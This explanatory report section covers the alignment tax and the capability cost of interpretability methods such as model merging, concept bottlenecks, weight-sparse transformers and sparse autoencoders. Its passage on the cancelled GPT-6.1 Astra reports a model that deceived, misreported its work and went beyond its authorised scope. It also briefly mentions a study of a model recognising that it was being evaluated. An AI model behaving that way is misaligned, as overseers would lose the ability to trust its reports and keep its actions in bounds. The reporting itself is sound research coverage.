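Researchers have tried to reduce the capability lost to safety training by changing the data, the weights and the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adopts the idea that safety data should resemble what the model itself would write. It also cites RPSA, which freezes the weights most important for reasoning, and evidence that safety training with shorter chains of thought balances safety and reasoning better. That evidence seems to conflict with Huang's results, in which the shortest chains did the most damage, although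 DirectRefusal's fixed wording may have mattered more than its length.

Another remedy is model merging, which in its simplest form averages the weights from before and after alignment:

merged weights = α × aligned weights + (1 − α) × original weights

A developer can trace out a frontier without further training by varying α between 0 and 1 and measuring safety and capability at each setting. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers who first studied the alignment tax comprehensively found that merging worked better than the other methods they tried. They had measured losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after RLHF. The survey also reports that merging and a newer method both left a slight loss.

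*SAVeR²* is a November 2026 attempt to add safety without losing general capability. It first trains the model on examples of reasoning about safety, then selects practice questions of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples several of the model's answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely. The questions are moderate because if every answer is safe, or none is, no answer scores above average and the model learns nothing. Because the model trains on its own answers, this stage should also disturb its other skills less than imitating someone else's refusals would.

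Some alignment methods do impose an alignment tax, which has ranged from over 30 points to less than zero. Researchers have repeatedly reduced it by improving the methods, and nobody has shown that it must be positive. But the methods with the smallest tax often changed behaviour less, so developers should compare methods at the same level of safety.

### A cost in time

Safety concerns can also delay a release without making any model less capable. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse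 than its predecessor in separate evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done.

The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra left customers using the weaker GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people had expected the new model to be a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. But nothing in these reports suggests that safety training had made GPT-6.1 Astra less capable.

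Suppose the current model completes 60% of a customer's tasks and the withheld one would have completed 70%. If an acceptable model that also completes 70% arrives two months later, the customer loses ten percentage points for those two months and nothing after that. An alignment tax of ten points would last as long as the customer used the model. In OpenAI's case the wait was short, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in the newsletter *AI #195* (2026). Only a comparison of that model before and after the work needed to make it acceptable could show whether the work also lowered its capability.

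The episode does count against assuming that capability and safety rise together. A stronger model behaved worse than its predecessor on tests its developer considered important enough to cancel a launch over. Reasoning training had a similar effect on the models Huang and colleagues tested.

### Building named concepts into a language model

Safety training changes how a language model behaves but leaves it as hard to understand as before. Some researchers have therefore made interpretability part of the design. A concept bottleneck forces a network to base its prediction on a layer of concepts with human names, such as "court procedure" or "negative opinion". The last step is a weighted sum, so a reader can see how much each concept contributed. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this often lowers accuracy. The list of concepts may omit information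 the task requires, and the bottleneck then discards it.

The list can be good enough for narrow tasks. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, report that their models classify text about as well as black boxes, and sometimes better, but describe generating text as the harder problem. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applied the design to models of protein sequences with 24 million to 3 billion parameters. These models used more than 700 concepts and predicted hidden parts of a sequence about as well as standard models.

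General text needs far more concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs with over 33,000 named concepts. The team first had to label more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with these concepts. Steerling fills in blanks within a block of 64 tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right, but the team also tested the design on ordinary left-to-right models.

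Just before the network picks a token, its internal signal is a list of numbers, h. Steerling splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The part k comes from the named concepts, u comes from further concepts that the model learned by itself and nobody has named, and ε is whatever remains. Each candidate token y has its own list of weights W_y, and its score is:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

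Suppose the word "appeal" gets 3.0 points from named concepts, 1.0 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. Together, the concepts account for 4.0 of the 4.5 points, or 89%. Steerling's average on this measure is 88%. But the measure counts both kinds of concept, and the model has three unnamed concepts for every named one. In the example, named concepts alone account for only 67% of the score.

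The remainder, ε, is defined as everything that k and u miss, so the three parts always add up to h, and the network can still make any prediction that an ordinary one could. By the inequality, the design need not reduce capability. The team also tried removing ε, which forced every prediction through the concepts and so ruled out some predictions the network could otherwise make. Capability fell so much that they put ε back.

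### How the cost of concepts changes with scale

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing budgets. They report that the layer causes a small penalty that stays the same as the budget grows. Because the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the network grows, the layer's share of all parameters falls from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling and, by their estimate, less than 1% in the largest models.

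This also makes the results harder to interpret. For left-to-right models, the lowest achievable prediction error fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slope to the smallest interpretable models, which start at a disadvantage because concepts use up so much of their capacity. They do not take it as evidence that interpretable models would eventually overtake ordinary ones. Their best forecast of Steerling's error was 2.61 and the actual error was 2.72, so the full-size model did slightly worse than predicted from the small ones.

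Steerling's scores are respectable for its size and the compute it used. The table compares it with other open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The average covers seven benchmarks.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9% | 13.1% | 48.2% |
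| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2% | 17.4% | 49.3% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4% | 48.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3% | 46.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9% | 70.3% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7% | 67.5% | 67.3% |

Steerling scores about six points below the average of the other six models and almost 16 below the best. The models differ in data, compute and design, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the performance lost by using the concepts. Comparing Steerling with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data with the same compute, would separate these effects. All seven models are also far weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

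The concept layer lets developers change the model's output directly by adding a concept's signal while the model generates text. In the first version, adding the signal never worked for about a third of less common concepts. The team then added short phases that trained the model to respond to these signals, with essentially no change in benchmark scores. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for writing quality.

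| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, asked for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| First version, concept added internally | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Improved version, concept added internally | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In this 2026 case, interpretability gave developers more control over a model, but the writing got worse. After the extra training, the overall score only matched the one the earlier version got when simply asked for the concept. The improved version also scored 17 points higher on MMLU, but the concepts contributed little to that gain. The team plotted the training schedule against benchmark scores and traced the earlier version's weakness to a schedule that hid too many words at once.

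### Removing most of the connections

Steerling's concepts explain the last step of a prediction, but the network that computes h is still a black box. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole computation readable. After each training step, their program keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated tasks, so each part of the network tends to do something simpler.

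The team trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in the circuit. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

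The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another detects whether the mark was single or double. A later component copies the type of mark from that position. The team also found that destroying the circuit ruined the model's performance on the task.

Understanding a circuit let the team predict a mistake. Another small sparse model has to determine whether to close one list or a list within a list. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability, which nobody could interpret, failed in the same way, so the explanation of the sparse model also revealed a weakness in them.

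Sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to use, as ordinary models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the difference, but they think it unlikely that sparse models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones, or that anyone will build a leading model this way.

For a network of a given total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. When the team made the network larger but kept the same number of remaining weights, the circuits became smaller and the predictions improved, because a larger network has more ways to arrange the same number of connections. However, the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of remaining weights, and interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day even for simple tasks.

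*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. In the sparse models tested, a substantial share of the remaining weights could be explained individually, which was not true of an ordinary model with 70 million parameters. This makes the sparse models easier to study but does not reduce the trade-off they require.

Steerling and the sparse models suggest that the size of the trade-off depends on how much of the computation people want to read. The trade-off is small for a layer of named concepts with a remainder, but that layer explains only the last step. A network that people can follow throughout needs at least a hundred times as much computing as an ordinary one to reach the same capability. Gao and colleagues propose using sparse models to study larger ones. They have trained "bridges" that translate between the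 signals of a sparse model and those of an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's signals, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. So far they have tried this only on small models.

### Explaining a finished model

Developers can also leave a language model as it is and interpret its internal signals afterwards. One obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the model's signals as a long list of features, almost all of them zero at any moment. It has two steps:

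features: f = ReLU(Ax + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x is the model's signal, A and b are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, and the SAE rebuilds the signal by adding up the active features' directions. In the standard version, training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps total feature activity as low as possible. Suppose the signal is (1.2, 1.6) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild the signal exactly with 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, for a total of 2.8, or with 2.0 of the third alone. The second solution has the lower penalty, so the SAE describes the signal with a single feature. Researchers then look at the texts that activate the feature most and try to name it.

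A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce the model's capability, but its usefulness is in doubt. Like a heat map, a feature it finds can look meaningful without being useful, and in 2025 researchers began to compare SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets to test whether features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help to detect a property of a text from a model's internal signals. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier such as logistic regression that researchers train directly on those signals. The team chose conditions in which meaningful features ought to help, such as few examples, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. SAE-based classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods and using validation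 data to choose the best method each time did not consistently improve the results. SAEs also seemed good at revealing misleading patterns and bad labels in the data, but the team got similar results with simpler methods.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results in March 2025, in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, linear probes on the raw signals did better than probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, particularly for kinds of request missing from the training data. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

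In both tests, researchers had labelled examples of what they wanted to find, which suits a linear probe. An SAE needs no labels, so it may still be useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the photographers' tag in the horse pictures, though that advantage is harder to measure. In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, said it was turning to tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that stand in for important safety problems. One influence was Anthropic's study of whether its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model recognised that it was being evaluated.

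An SAE or a probe that monitors a deployed model takes computing power to run, and every false alarm may interrupt harmless work. Developers can measure the computing power and the interruptions, and compare both with the number of real problems the monitor catches.
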